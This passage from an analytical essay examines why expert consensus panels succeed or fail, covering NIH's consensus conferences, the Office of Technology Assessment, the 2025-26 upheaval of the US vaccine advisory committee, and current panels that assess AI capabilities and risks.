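The sponsor was responsible for some of the faults. Klausner said he had always intended the advisory board to make the institute's recommendation, using the evidence from the conference. If he had announced this prominently beforehand, the board's decision would have looked less like a search for a better answer. Rimer, who led the board when it reconsidered the question, had earlier sat on the conference's planning committee and spoken to the panel. However fair she was, someone without those earlier roles would have been a better choice.

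### Would a better procedure have saved the verdict?

Some of the opposition was beyond any panel's control. The American Cancer Society had for years advised women in their forties to have mammograms, radiologists had attacked the institute's 1993 review in much the same terms, and members of Congress had already berated the institute for changing its mind. Leaving the choice to women was also bound to disappoint those who wanted a doctor to tell them what to do.

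By comparison, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a standing panel, had a systematic review, fixed grades for its recommendations and far more than one night to write when it issued its advice on breast screening in November 2009. The review again put the reduction in deaths at about 15%, or one death prevented for every 1,904 women invited to screening. The task force gave routine screening for women in their forties a C and left the decision to each woman and her doctor. As The Cancer Letter recounts, the health secretary almost immediately distanced the government from the recommendation, and within three weeks the Senate had voted to disregard it when deciding what insurers must cover. When the task force proposed essentially the same advice in 2015, a senator promised to overturn it again.

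Insurance rules had made the fight worse. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private insurers must pay in full for services that the task force grades A or B, but not for those it grades C. A woman who wanted a mammogram therefore had good reason to oppose a verdict that left the choice to her, because she might have to pay for it herself. The 1997 panel had avoided this problem by recommending that insurers pay for mammograms for women who chose to have them.

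Better evidence came from a British trial that the 1997 panel had mentioned as under way. The trial offered women yearly mammograms from about the age of 40. In the final results, published in 2020, the women invited had 25% fewer deaths from breast cancer in the first ten years. The investigators estimated that screening prevented about one death per 1,000 women, which is at the top of the panel's range of 0 to 10 per 10,000.

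In April 2024 the task force changed its advice and recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74, with a grade of B. It cited rising rates of breast cancer among women in their forties and the higher death rate among Black women, whom the early trials had mostly left out. It also relied on models, which estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent about 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over their lifetimes. Critics of the 1997 panel can fairly say that official advice now matches theirs. But the estimated benefit is still about one death prevented per 1,000 women, and a woman who accepts that figure can reasonably prefer to wait until she is 50.

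## Whether panels change anything, and why programmes end

People fought over the 1997 verdict because they expected doctors, insurers and millions of women to act on it. But ten years earlier, RAND researchers had found little sign that doctors changed what they did after an NIH conference. They evaluated how well NIH publicised its statements and how the conferences affected doctors' knowledge, attitudes and practice. *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) presents the main findings.

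### What the hospital records showed

The most telling evidence came from patients' records, which Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues at RAND analysed in 1987. They took recommendations from four conferences and checked how often doctors in a random sample of hospitals had followed them. They did this for three separate years, which began two years before each conference, one year before it, and nine months after it. The physician Harold Sox, in *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns*, gives the results for four of the recommendations:

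| Recommendation | Starting two years before | Starting one year before | Starting nine months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and the lymph nodes in the armpit in early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Test every primary breast tumour for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Let low-risk women who have had a caesarean try labour | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| X-ray the coronary arteries of patients first admitted with unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

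In the year after the conference, doctors met six of RAND's 11 criteria less than half the time. Practice moved towards the recommendations both before and after the conferences, but more slowly after them.

Of these four, only the receptor test became significantly more common when RAND compared the year after the conference with the whole period before it. Sox concludes that this conference seems to have made a difference, but the figures don't really support that. The rate rose from an average of 66% over the two earlier years to 86%, but it had already reached 78% before the panel met. When doctors are already adopting a practice, a before-and-after comparison includes part of that trend in the conference's apparent effect.

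It would be fairer to extend the earlier trend and see whether practice beat it. The midpoints of the last two periods are 1.75 years apart. Trials of labour had been rising by 5 percentage points a year, so without a conference they might have reached

11 + 5 × 1.75 ≈ 20%.

The actual figure was 29%, so the caesarean conference may have had some effect, although RAND's own test did not detect one. The same calculation for receptor tests gives 120%, which is impossible. Growth in their use had to slow as it became nearly universal, so the figures can't show whether the conference helped. Two years of data are also a weak basis for a trend.

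RAND could also have missed some of the conferences' influence. The last period it studied ended 21 months after each conference, and some changes take longer. Planning a conference took over a year, so some doctors may have heard about the debate and changed their practice before the panel met. And RAND had no comparison group of doctors who had never heard the news.

Clinical trials also had little visible effect on practice. Harvey Fineberg, who had addressed the liver transplant panel, examined 28 studies of whether trials had influenced doctors. Only ten were suitable for analysis, and only two of those had strong evidence that a trial had changed what doctors did. If large trials rarely had a visible effect, it is not surprising that a panel's summary of them didn't either.

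### Why doctors can agree and change nothing

Many doctors had heard of the recommendations, since Kosecoff and her colleagues thought NIH had been moderately successful in reaching the right audience. But a doctor has to do more than hear about a statement. Suppose that 60% of obstetricians hear about a recommendation and 70% of those agree with it. Half of the ones who agree are free to change what they do, and 40% of that half weren't doing it already. The share who change is

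0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 8%.

None of the steps looks hopeless, yet a survey after a year would barely detect the result.

According to Sox, doctors are more likely to adopt a new practice if, among other things, it fits their existing theories, is easy to learn and concerns a dangerous condition. Payment also affects adoption, because doctors who earn a fee for each procedure have a reason to do more of them, while those on prepaid plans have a reason to do fewer. Respected specialists can persuade their colleagues too, which is a problem for a neutral panel because it leaves out many of those specialists.

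Vaginal birth after a caesarean shows how much the effect of guidance depends on the setting. In the mid-1980s about 5% of American women who had had a caesarean gave birth vaginally, and by 1996 about 28% did. Doctors then became more worried about ruptures of the womb. In 1999 the obstetricians' professional body advised hospitals to offer a trial of labour only if a team was immediately available to operate. Many small hospitals stopped offering it, and the rate fell below 10%.

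In 2010 a second NIH panel called a trial of labour a reasonable option for many of these women, much as the first had 30 years earlier. It also urged the professional bodies to reconsider the requirement for an immediately available team. An obstetrician who agreed with the whole statement might still have been unable to follow it because her hospital had no anaesthetist on duty at night, but the professional bodies could relax the requirement.

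### Changing what researchers study

When the evidence is thin and a panel mainly finds gaps, it may do more good by influencing research than by influencing doctors. In 2007 Barry Portnoy and colleagues studied whether the conferences held between 1998 and 2001 had stimulated research funded by NIH. This is hard to establish because an institute had to co-sponsor each conference, and an institute that helps pay for a meeting on a disease is probably already interested in funding research on it. More grants after the conference might therefore reflect the institute's interest rather than the panel's advice.

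One way to get around this problem is to compare the studies a panel asked for with similar ones it left out. Before the conference, outside specialists could list 20 studies worth doing. Suppose the panel recommends ten of them, and five years later NIH has funded six of those ten and five of the ten the panel left out. The panel would then have made little difference, even though NIH had funded most of its requests.

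### Being followed and being right

None of this work measured whether the panels were right. RAND counted any departure from the breast surgery recommendation as a failure to comply. Some of the surgeons who departed from it were probably still doing an older, more drastic operation, but others may have been removing only the tumour. By 1990 trials had shown that women with early breast cancer lived as long after removal of the tumour followed by radiotherapy as after mastectomy. Another NIH panel then preferred the smaller operation with radiotherapy for most of these women, so some surgeons who ignored the earlier statement may already have been doing what the later panel preferred.

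Nobody seems to have checked NIH's statements systematically against later evidence. The closest work concerns panels that use rating scales. In a study published in 2001 by Harry Hemingway and colleagues, nine experts rated two heart procedures on a scale of 1 to 9 for different types of patient. The researchers then followed patients at three London hospitals, where doctors treated them without regard to the ratings. By the panel's criteria, bypass surgery was appropriate for 1,353 of the patients, but 26% of these received only medical treatment. These patients died or had a non-fatal heart attack at about four times the rate of those who had the surgery.

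That is encouraging, because the panel made its ratings before anyone knew how these patients would fare, but it isn't proof. Although the researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, doctors may have withheld surgery from people who were frail in ways nobody recorded.

A similar check on NIH would identify every claim in its statements that later trials had tested. Including all of them is important because selected examples could make the programme look as good or as bad as the person choosing them wanted. A researcher would also need to know how often a simpler method, such as asking two epidemiologists to read the same papers, would have reached the same answer.

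### The reforms of 1990

The Institute of Medicine's committee had RAND's results when it proposed reforms in its 1990 report for the National Academies. NIH's guidelines described a conference's purpose as evaluating the evidence and producing a useful statement. The committee wanted NIH to say openly that the ultimate goal was to change behaviour, so that doctors would take up good treatments sooner, abandon obsolete ones and avoid those of little value. It also wanted NIH to state each conference's purpose and audience, since insurers and surgeons need different things from a statement.

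A programme that declares a goal can check whether it is meeting that goal. But a panel under pressure to change behaviour has a reason to sound more certain than it is. The committee's other proposals would have helped to restrain that tendency. According to the Institute of Medicine's summary, NIH should give panels evidence already graded for quality, and each panel should agree on a definition of consensus before it begins and print it in its statement. The panel should also publish any well-reasoned minority opinion, or say that there was none.

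The committee also wanted NIH to keep testing new methods and measuring the programme's effects, and advised it to hold fewer conferences if it couldn't afford to run them all properly. It thought the coordinating office should be closer to NIH's director, and saw no particular advantage in keeping it within NIH's Office of Disease Prevention.

NIH later commissioned systematic reviews, and the 2010 Alzheimer's panel worked with graded evidence. But the Office of Disease Prevention, which still housed the programme, closed it in 2013.

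### Why NIH closed the programme

NIH explained that other organisations now did the job. Few organisations reviewed medical evidence in 1977, but many did by 2013. NIH named the US Preventive Services Task Force, a similar task force on community health, the National Academies and the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that produces systematic reviews.

This is true, but it doesn't explain the timing, because all of those organisations had existed for well over a decade. They also didn't offer quite the same thing. Cochrane's reviewers summarise studies and don't make recommendations, and the two task forces deal only with prevention. None of the four reads its draft aloud to an audience of critics. NIH may have expected nobody to miss these public readings, and few people did.

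Cost is a weaker explanation for the end of the NIH programme than it might seem. Even if each conference had cost ten times the $116,000 typical of the late 1980s, three a year would have taken about 0.01% of NIH's 2013 budget of roughly $29 billion. The process was slow, and a full systematic review made it slower, but the replacement programme also relied on such reviews.

Fins calls evidence-based medicine, whose hierarchy put expert opinion near the bottom, the consensus panel's "death knell". But the NIH programme lasted about two decades after the movement emerged in the early 1990s, and it adopted systematic reviews along the way. The hierarchy also ranks opinion offered in place of studies, whereas NIH's later panels gave their opinion of what studies meant. GRADE, which came out of the same movement, still needs a panel to make the recommendation. Even so, Fins is partly right.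 Once a good review exists, a conference is justified only by what it adds, and NIH's reason for closing the programme was, in effect, that it no longer added enough.

Weak influence probably wasn't why the programme ended, since NIH could have acted on RAND's results in 1987. By the end the programme had some influence, though mostly through other organisations. In March 2013 one of its last panels advised against adopting a new one-step test for diabetes in pregnancy until there was better evidence. The obstetricians' professional body kept the older two-step test. The American Diabetes Association had endorsed the new test, but from 2014 it accepted either.

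Political trouble is an even less likely cause, because the programme lasted another 16 years after the 1997 dispute. The most plausible explanation is that someone decided the office could use its time better. The programme had able competitors and a minor place in a large agency, and few outsiders depended on its statements.

### A successor, and patients who wanted specialists

NIH replaced the conferences with a programme called Pathways to Prevention, which identifies gaps in research. A panel without a stake in the topic still reads a systematic review and hears from speakers, but it now posts its draft report online for several weeks of public comment. This ended the overnight drafting that caused so much trouble in 1997.

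The argument over neutral panels continued. In December 2014 the programme held a workshop on myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), an illness in which even mild exertion can make patients worse for days. NIH chose panellists who were not specialists in it, and many patients and advocates objected months before the meeting. Doctors had a long history of dismissing the illness as psychological, and patients feared that panellists new to the subject would share that prejudice. On most topics someone who has published nothing is reasonably neutral, but patients thought that in this case the specialists were the ones who had overcome a common bias.

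They also objected to the evidence review. Researchers had defined the illness in several ways, and one of these, the Oxford definition, required little more than six months of disabling fatigue. A trial that used it could include people with quite different conditions. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in an exercise trial have ME/CFS and get worse by 3 points on some scale of health, while the other 40 are tired for other reasons and improve by 10. The average change is

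0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = +2.2 points,

so the trial would seem to show that exercise helps, although it harmed everyone with the illness.

In its final report in 2015, the panel accepted this criticism and recommended that researchers stop using the Oxford definition, which it thought could impair progress and cause harm. A year later the reviewers looked again at graded exercise therapy, in which patients gradually exercise more. When they excluded the trials that had used the Oxford definition, they found too little evidence that the therapy worked.

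The patients were right about the definition but too pessimistic about the panel, because outsiders could understand the problem once someone explained it. It would still have been better to ask patients and specialists about the definitions before the reviewers started than to leave the panel to discover that its main source of evidence had mixed different illnesses.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

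The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on technical questions. The office produced about 750 reports and avoided several of the problems that troubled NIH. Each study had an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, whose members only commented on the work. The staff were responsible for the text, so the panel did not have to water it down to reach agreement. The reports set out policy options and their likely consequences, usually without recommending one. Six senators and six representatives oversaw the office, with equal numbers from each party.

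In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. Republicans had won both houses the year before with a promise to cut spending, and they began with Congress's own budget. The office cost about $22 million a year, or 0.0015% of federal spending, so closing it saved almost nothing, but it showed that Congress was willing to cut its own staff. Critics said that the office's reports often came too late to inform votes and that other agencies could do the work. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's plans for missile defence.

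A panel's procedures can be fair to both sides and still leave one side with no reason to keep the panel. The office's board was divided equally between the parties, but this had not protected the office. It worked mainly for committee chairs, who in the House of Representatives had been Democrats for 40 years. Many of the new Republican members had never used one of its reports.

The claim that others could do the work proved mostly wrong. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, did not attempt its first technology assessment until 2002, and it set up a dedicated science and technology team only in 2019. Congress never repealed the law that created the old office, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

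### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices was in a stronger position than either of these. It has advised the CDC since 1964 on who should receive which vaccines, and most private insurers must by law cover a vaccine without charge if the committee recommends it. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He had called them a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026).

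Many of the people he chose instead were critics of vaccines, according to NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026). The new committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. In January 2026 the government cut the list of vaccines it recommended for all children, without waiting for the committee to vote. Together with changes made in October 2025, this reduced the number of diseases covered from 17 to 11, according to KFF (2026).

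The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, sued along with other medical groups. On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy ruled for them on three grounds, which Your Local Epidemiologist, in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, a newsletter that welcomed the ruling, sets out:

- The government had bypassed the committee, although several laws tie benefits to its recommendations.
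- The new committee was not fairly balanced, as the law on advisory committees requires. Kennedy had replaced the members in about two days without the normal vetting.
- The government had given no adequate reason for abandoning its established process.

Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had any meaningful experience in vaccines. That is easier for a judge to determine than how many sceptics a fair committee needs, because anyone can look up whether a member has worked on vaccines.

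The ruling was a preliminary injunction, which means Judge Murphy found that the plaintiffs were likely to win and needed protection until the case was decided. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), the ruling suspended 13 appointments, the January schedule and every vote the new committee had taken.

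The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because the court might block his next choices too. The chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained what entitled him to block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The appeal court had apparently not ruled by early December.

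Although a court can undo improper appointments, the country still has no working committee. The CDC has invited nominations, but Kennedy has seated nobody, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. In August the FDA approved a new type of flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Without a recommendation from the committee, most private insurers don't have to pay for it, and pharmacists in some states aren't allowed to give it. Experts interviewed by the Guardian said nothing prevented Kennedy from appointing members by the proper procedure, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*. UA.News' *Three measles-related deaths reported in the US* quotes a warning from Noel Brewer, one of the dismissed members, that new recommendations usually take 12 to 18 months, while a measles outbreak was accelerating.

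The old members had fixed terms, which did not protect them. Congress could forbid a health secretary to dismiss advisers without good cause, but the Supreme Court has made that difficult. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), it upheld the Preventive Services Task Force's power over what insurers must cover, partly because the secretary can remove the task force's members at will. People whose votes bind insurers must answer to someone, who may use that control to get the votes he wants. An NIH statement was not binding, so politicians had less to gain by choosing the panel.

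The task force is also one of the bodies NIH thought it could safely leave its work to. In September 2026 Kennedy named eight people to it, and four received permission to keep shares in drug and health companies. Cronin's *Half of Kennedy's Appointees to Panel Can Keep Drug Stocks*, a partly AI-written summary of a New York Times report, adds that the government had previously expected candidates to sell such shares or withdraw.

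### What happened to public trust

Polls suggest that the new vaccine schedule has reduced trust in public health, although Kennedy predicted it would rebuild that trust. In a January 2026 KFF poll, 53% of people who had heard about the change said it made them trust the federal health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more.

Trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026). Not all of that was due to the federal upheaval, because trust in state health departments fell too, from 80% to 66%. If the states' decline shows what would have happened to the CDC anyway, the additional fall was

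(50 − 77) − (66 − 80) = −13 percentage points.

This estimate may be too low, since anger at the federal government could have extended to the states. It also reflects everything that happened at the CDC that year, not just the dismissals. In September 2025, for example, President Trump linked acetaminophen use in pregnancy to autism without good evidence.

Trust had been falling for years before that. *New poll*, a report from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, puts the share of people who trusted the CDC on vaccines at 63% in September 2023 and 50% in autumn 2025. KFF found 47% in January 2026. Among Democrats, trust fell from 88% in September 2023 to 55% in January 2026. Among Republicans, it was 43% that January, about the same as the previous September. The new committee had driven away many of the CDC's supporters, or at least had not kept them, and it had not won over the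 sceptics Kennedy said he was acting for.

People still listen to experts. In a March 2026 Axios/Ipsos poll, 35% had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics' vaccine guidelines than in the CDC's, and only 8% preferred the CDC's, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*. KFF reports that by the same month, 30 states had stopped using the CDC's recommendations as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines. Those states may be slow to return, because they can no longer be sure who will be on a federal panel from one year to the next.

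### How to see the end coming

| Cause | Example | Early signs | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can do the work | NIH programme | Doctors and insurers cite other groups' reviews. Few people outside the agency ask for a new panel. | Take questions that reviewers leave open, and let critics challenge the draft in public. |
| Statements change little | NIH programme in the 1980s | Practice moves no faster after a statement than before it. | Find out beforehand who would have to act and what stops them. Measure the trend, not just before and after. |
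| The people affected reject the panel | ME/CFS workshop | Patients object to the members or definitions before the panel meets. | Ask patients and specialists to check the definitions before the review begins. |
| The funder sees no use for it | Office of Technology Assessment | Only one party uses the reports. They arrive after the vote. | Answer requests from both parties, publish short interim reports, and seek funding for several years at a time. |
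| An official wants different advice | Vaccine committee | The official attacks members' motives, skips the usual vetting or announces decisions before the panel has voted. | Write the required expertise into law and let outside bodies nominate members. Have independent groups ready to publish their own advice. |

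## Panels that already judge AI

AI companies may replace the systems a panel is studying before it finishes its report, whereas a drug stays the same while a panel assesses it. At least six bodies still try to judge what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The first four below produce agreed judgements, and the last two publish the spread of individual experts' answers.

- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.
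- Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the research on general-purpose AI with more than 100 contributing experts. It was the report's second edition.
- The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the European Commission formal alerts about dangerous models.
- In the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US committee assessed what AI might do for biology and for people who want to misuse it.
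- The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported the first forecasts from its 339 experts.
- Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put questions about 24 risks to 272 experts. It was a Delphi study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

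| Body | Who sets the questions | Who chooses the members | What outsiders see | Who decides what to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The General Assembly, which excluded military uses | The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them | An annual report and shorter briefs | Member states |
| International AI Safety Report | The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for it | A chair leads the writers, and governments nominate advisers | A report | Each government |
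| EU scientific panel | The AI Act | The European Commission | Members' declarations of interests | The Commission |
| National Academies committee | The sponsoring agencies and the Academies | The Academies | Open meetings and a report | The agencies |
| LEAP | The institute's researchers | The institute's researchers | Forecasts and reasons | Anyone who uses them |
| MIT Delphi study | The research team | The team set entry requirements, and some experts nominated themselves | Ratings, comments and data | Anyone who uses them |

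### Who sets the questions

When the General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025, it limited the panel to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore left out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological misuse that concerns the military.

This is a large omission. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for their top three concerns, the largest share (26.8%) chose a category that combines weapons and cyberattacks. Many states would probably have refused to let a UN panel examine their weapons, so the panel may not have been possible without this limit. But if its report contains little about weapons, readers can't infer from that how large the risk is. The Reye's syndrome conference had a similar gap, because its planners left aspirin off the list.

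The National Academies committee let outsiders hear what its sponsors wanted. On 21 June 2024, officials from the National Security Council and the Defense Department explained their request at a public meeting and were then scheduled to discuss it with the committee for half an hour. NIH's liver transplant conference would have been more credible if its officials and surgeons had done the same.

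The MIT-led team took its 24 risks from an earlier review of 74 lists drawn up by other people. This made it harder to leave out an awkward topic, but it didn't guarantee that the experts could rate every risk. One of the risks was harm to AI systems themselves, if they turn out to have welfare or rights. The team's scale measured only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, so the experts had no sensible way to rate this risk, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts.

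### Who gets a seat

The UN Secretary-General picked his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly then appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

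The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the objections. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" the technology. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, alleging that he had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. The panel could respond to Ukraine's objection by publishing members' interests, but no choice of members would satisfy a government that doesn't want the UN to have such a panel.

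The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, no country has more than two, and almost half are women. But the UN did not try to balance their opinions on how dangerous AI is. A panel could have members from every region without including anyone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated.

The panel isn't neutral either. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for years about advanced AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who has campaigned against online disinformation. Other members have worked for companies such as Google and Alibaba. NIH would have turned most of these people away, but it would then have lost much of the panel's knowledge of how companies build AI systems.

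The EU chose a model closer to the NIH's. The AI Act requires panellists to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and to declare their interests publicly. This independence rule deprives the panel of inside knowledge, but the Act partly makes up for that by letting the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a company.

Some people also sit on more than one of these bodies. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the Safety Report as evidence that capabilities are still advancing. Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at Princeton, sits on the UN panel and took part in the Delphi study. This overlap isn't improper in such a small field, but it means that agreement between the UN panel and the Safety Report doesn't count as two independent judgements.

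### What forty people agreed to

The UN panel's members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026. According to the UN transcript of the launch briefing, Ressa said the members had written the report in about a month and a half. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and the result was the minimum that all the members agreed on.

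In its disclaimer, the panel claims only a "broad consensus" and says it doesn't expect any member to endorse every point.

These accounts can't both be literally true. If Ressa is right, any member could have kept a claim out of the report. If each of the 40 members independently had a 98% chance of accepting a claim, all of them would accept it only 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰), so the report would omit more than half of the claims that nearly everyone believes. If the disclaimer is right, the report may include claims that several members reject, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

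The British delegate had foreseen this problem. After the vote in February, he urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. Even a count of how many members supported each main finding would help.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated someone to the Safety Report's advisory panel. Bengio led the independent experts who wrote the report, and he and his colleagues note that they had full discretion over its content. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This lets them weaken the text but also makes it harder for them to disown it afterwards. Bengio told reporters at the UN briefing that political wrangling over the IPCC's summary was a reason to keep the science of AI separate from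 policy decisions.

A government with no control over the text can withdraw its support. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had commented on drafts of the Safety Report but declined to back the final version, although it had supported the first edition a year earlier. Line-by-line approval might have kept the Americans involved, but it would have given them a veto over what the scientists could say about American companies.

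The UN panel was less successful at expressing uncertainty. In its executive summary, it warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a probability of 1% or 60%, and the summary doesn't give a number. The IPCC's scale would have forced the members to choose a range or admit that they couldn't agree on one.

Even when the panel gave a range, it did not explain how much the difference between the two ends mattered. It cited a study in which the length of some software tasks that AI could complete had doubled every four to seven months, and wrote that if this continued, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 11 (2^(24/7)), while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64 (2⁶). A government planning for the slower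 rate could be badly unprepared for the faster one.

### A panel that can raise an alarm

The EU panel doesn't have to persuade the public, because it can start a legal process. Under the AI Act, this works roughly as follows:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules on "systemic risk".
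2. It sends the Commission an alert that sets out the facts and its reasons.
3. The Commission may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model.
4. If the risk is serious enough, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Act presumes that a model needs the stricter rules if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Alerts are therefore especially useful for models that took less computing power to train but turn out to be dangerous.

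A suspicion is a much lower standard than an agreed finding, and that is sensible when the next step is only an investigation. Suppose that investigating a harmless model costs 1 unit and failing to investigate a dangerous one costs 50. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the panel should raise the alarm when

50*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/51,

which is about 2%. A panel that waited until most of its members believed a model was dangerous would miss many that deserved a closer look. If the Commission could ban a model on the strength of an alert alone, false alarms would cost much more and the panel would need better evidence.

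The process has two weaknesses. The Commission can decide to do nothing, and outsiders may never learn why because the Act protects companies' confidential information. The process also has little track record, since the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models began only in August 2026.

### The virus that AI could not yet design

The National Academies committee made a judgement that later research could test. It concluded that AI tools could already help design fairly simple biological structures such as toxins, but that no existing tool could design a new virus. It thought one obstacle was a lack of suitable training data.

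The committee had heard from well-qualified people. The speakers at its public meeting in August 2024 included John Jumper of Google DeepMind and David Baker of the University of Washington, who two months later shared a Nobel prize for their work on proteins. The committee also heard from virologists and from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and is much more worried than most biologists about what AI might do.

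The report came out in March 2025. Six months later, King and colleagues posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used AI models trained on DNA sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

An official who read in October 2025 that AI couldn't design a new virus would have been misinformed. The committee wasn't strictly wrong, because it had described the tools that existed when it wrote. The new viruses were also far from being able to cause a pandemic. The researchers used a well-studied phage as a template, and its genome has only about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19. They also trained the models further on related phages and kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

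The committee could have prevented this by giving separate judgements on a small phage based on a known one, a modified human virus and an entirely new human virus, and by naming a result that would change each judgement. The 2025 paper would then have overturned only the first judgement.

The committee's view on toxins has held up better. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxic proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders missed many of them. They did this only on computers, so they did not show that the redesigned toxins would work. One of the researchers, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had spoken to the committee in August 2024. His team had started the project the year before and kept it confidential while suppliers repaired their software. Public sessions in a field like this are unavoidably limited,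 because speakers may not be free to disclose the most relevant thing they know.

### Forecasts that outsiders can score

Each month, LEAP's experts answer questions about AI's future and explain their reasoning, but they don't have to agree. They spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. For many questions they give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

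Because the experts give ranges, the researchers can separate two kinds of doubt that an agreed statement runs together. If each expert's forecast is a probability distribution,

total variance = average variance within the experts' forecasts + variance between the experts' means.

Suppose half the experts expect a benchmark score of about 40% and half expect about 80%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance within forecasts is 20² = 400. The experts' means are all 20 points from the overall mean of 60%, so the variance between them is also 400, and each source contributes half of the total. Murphy and colleagues found a similar split across their questions, with experts' own uncertainty explaining 49% of the variation and disagreement between them 51%. Discussion might reduce the disagreement, but it won't do much to reduce experts' own uncertainty if nobody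 knows the answer.

The early forecasts were less dramatic than AI company leaders' predictions. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like a "rapid progress" scenario and a 28% chance that it would look most like a "slow" one. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030.

That last forecast is less reliable than it looks because the researchers told the experts that the current figure was 2%, while a revised version of the source put it at about 4.1%. An expert who expected a ninefold increase would have answered 18% from the first figure and 37% from the second.

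The clearest check so far comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. In 2025, the experts' median forecast was that the best AI system would score 75% on the first three tiers by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier. Epoch had corrected many faulty problems, so the test had changed somewhat since the forecast. Even so, the median forecast was almost certainly much too low.

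Still, the published distribution shows that 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90%. The experts were also less wrong than the public, whose median forecast was 50%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

One benchmark can't show whether LEAP's experts are well calibrated. The institute needs many outcomes to check this, and about half should fall between an expert's 25th and 75th percentiles if the expert is well calibrated. Some of those outcomes should come from outside the laboratory. A model could solve every problem in FrontierMath while most offices hardly used it, and the forecast about working hours would then be too high.

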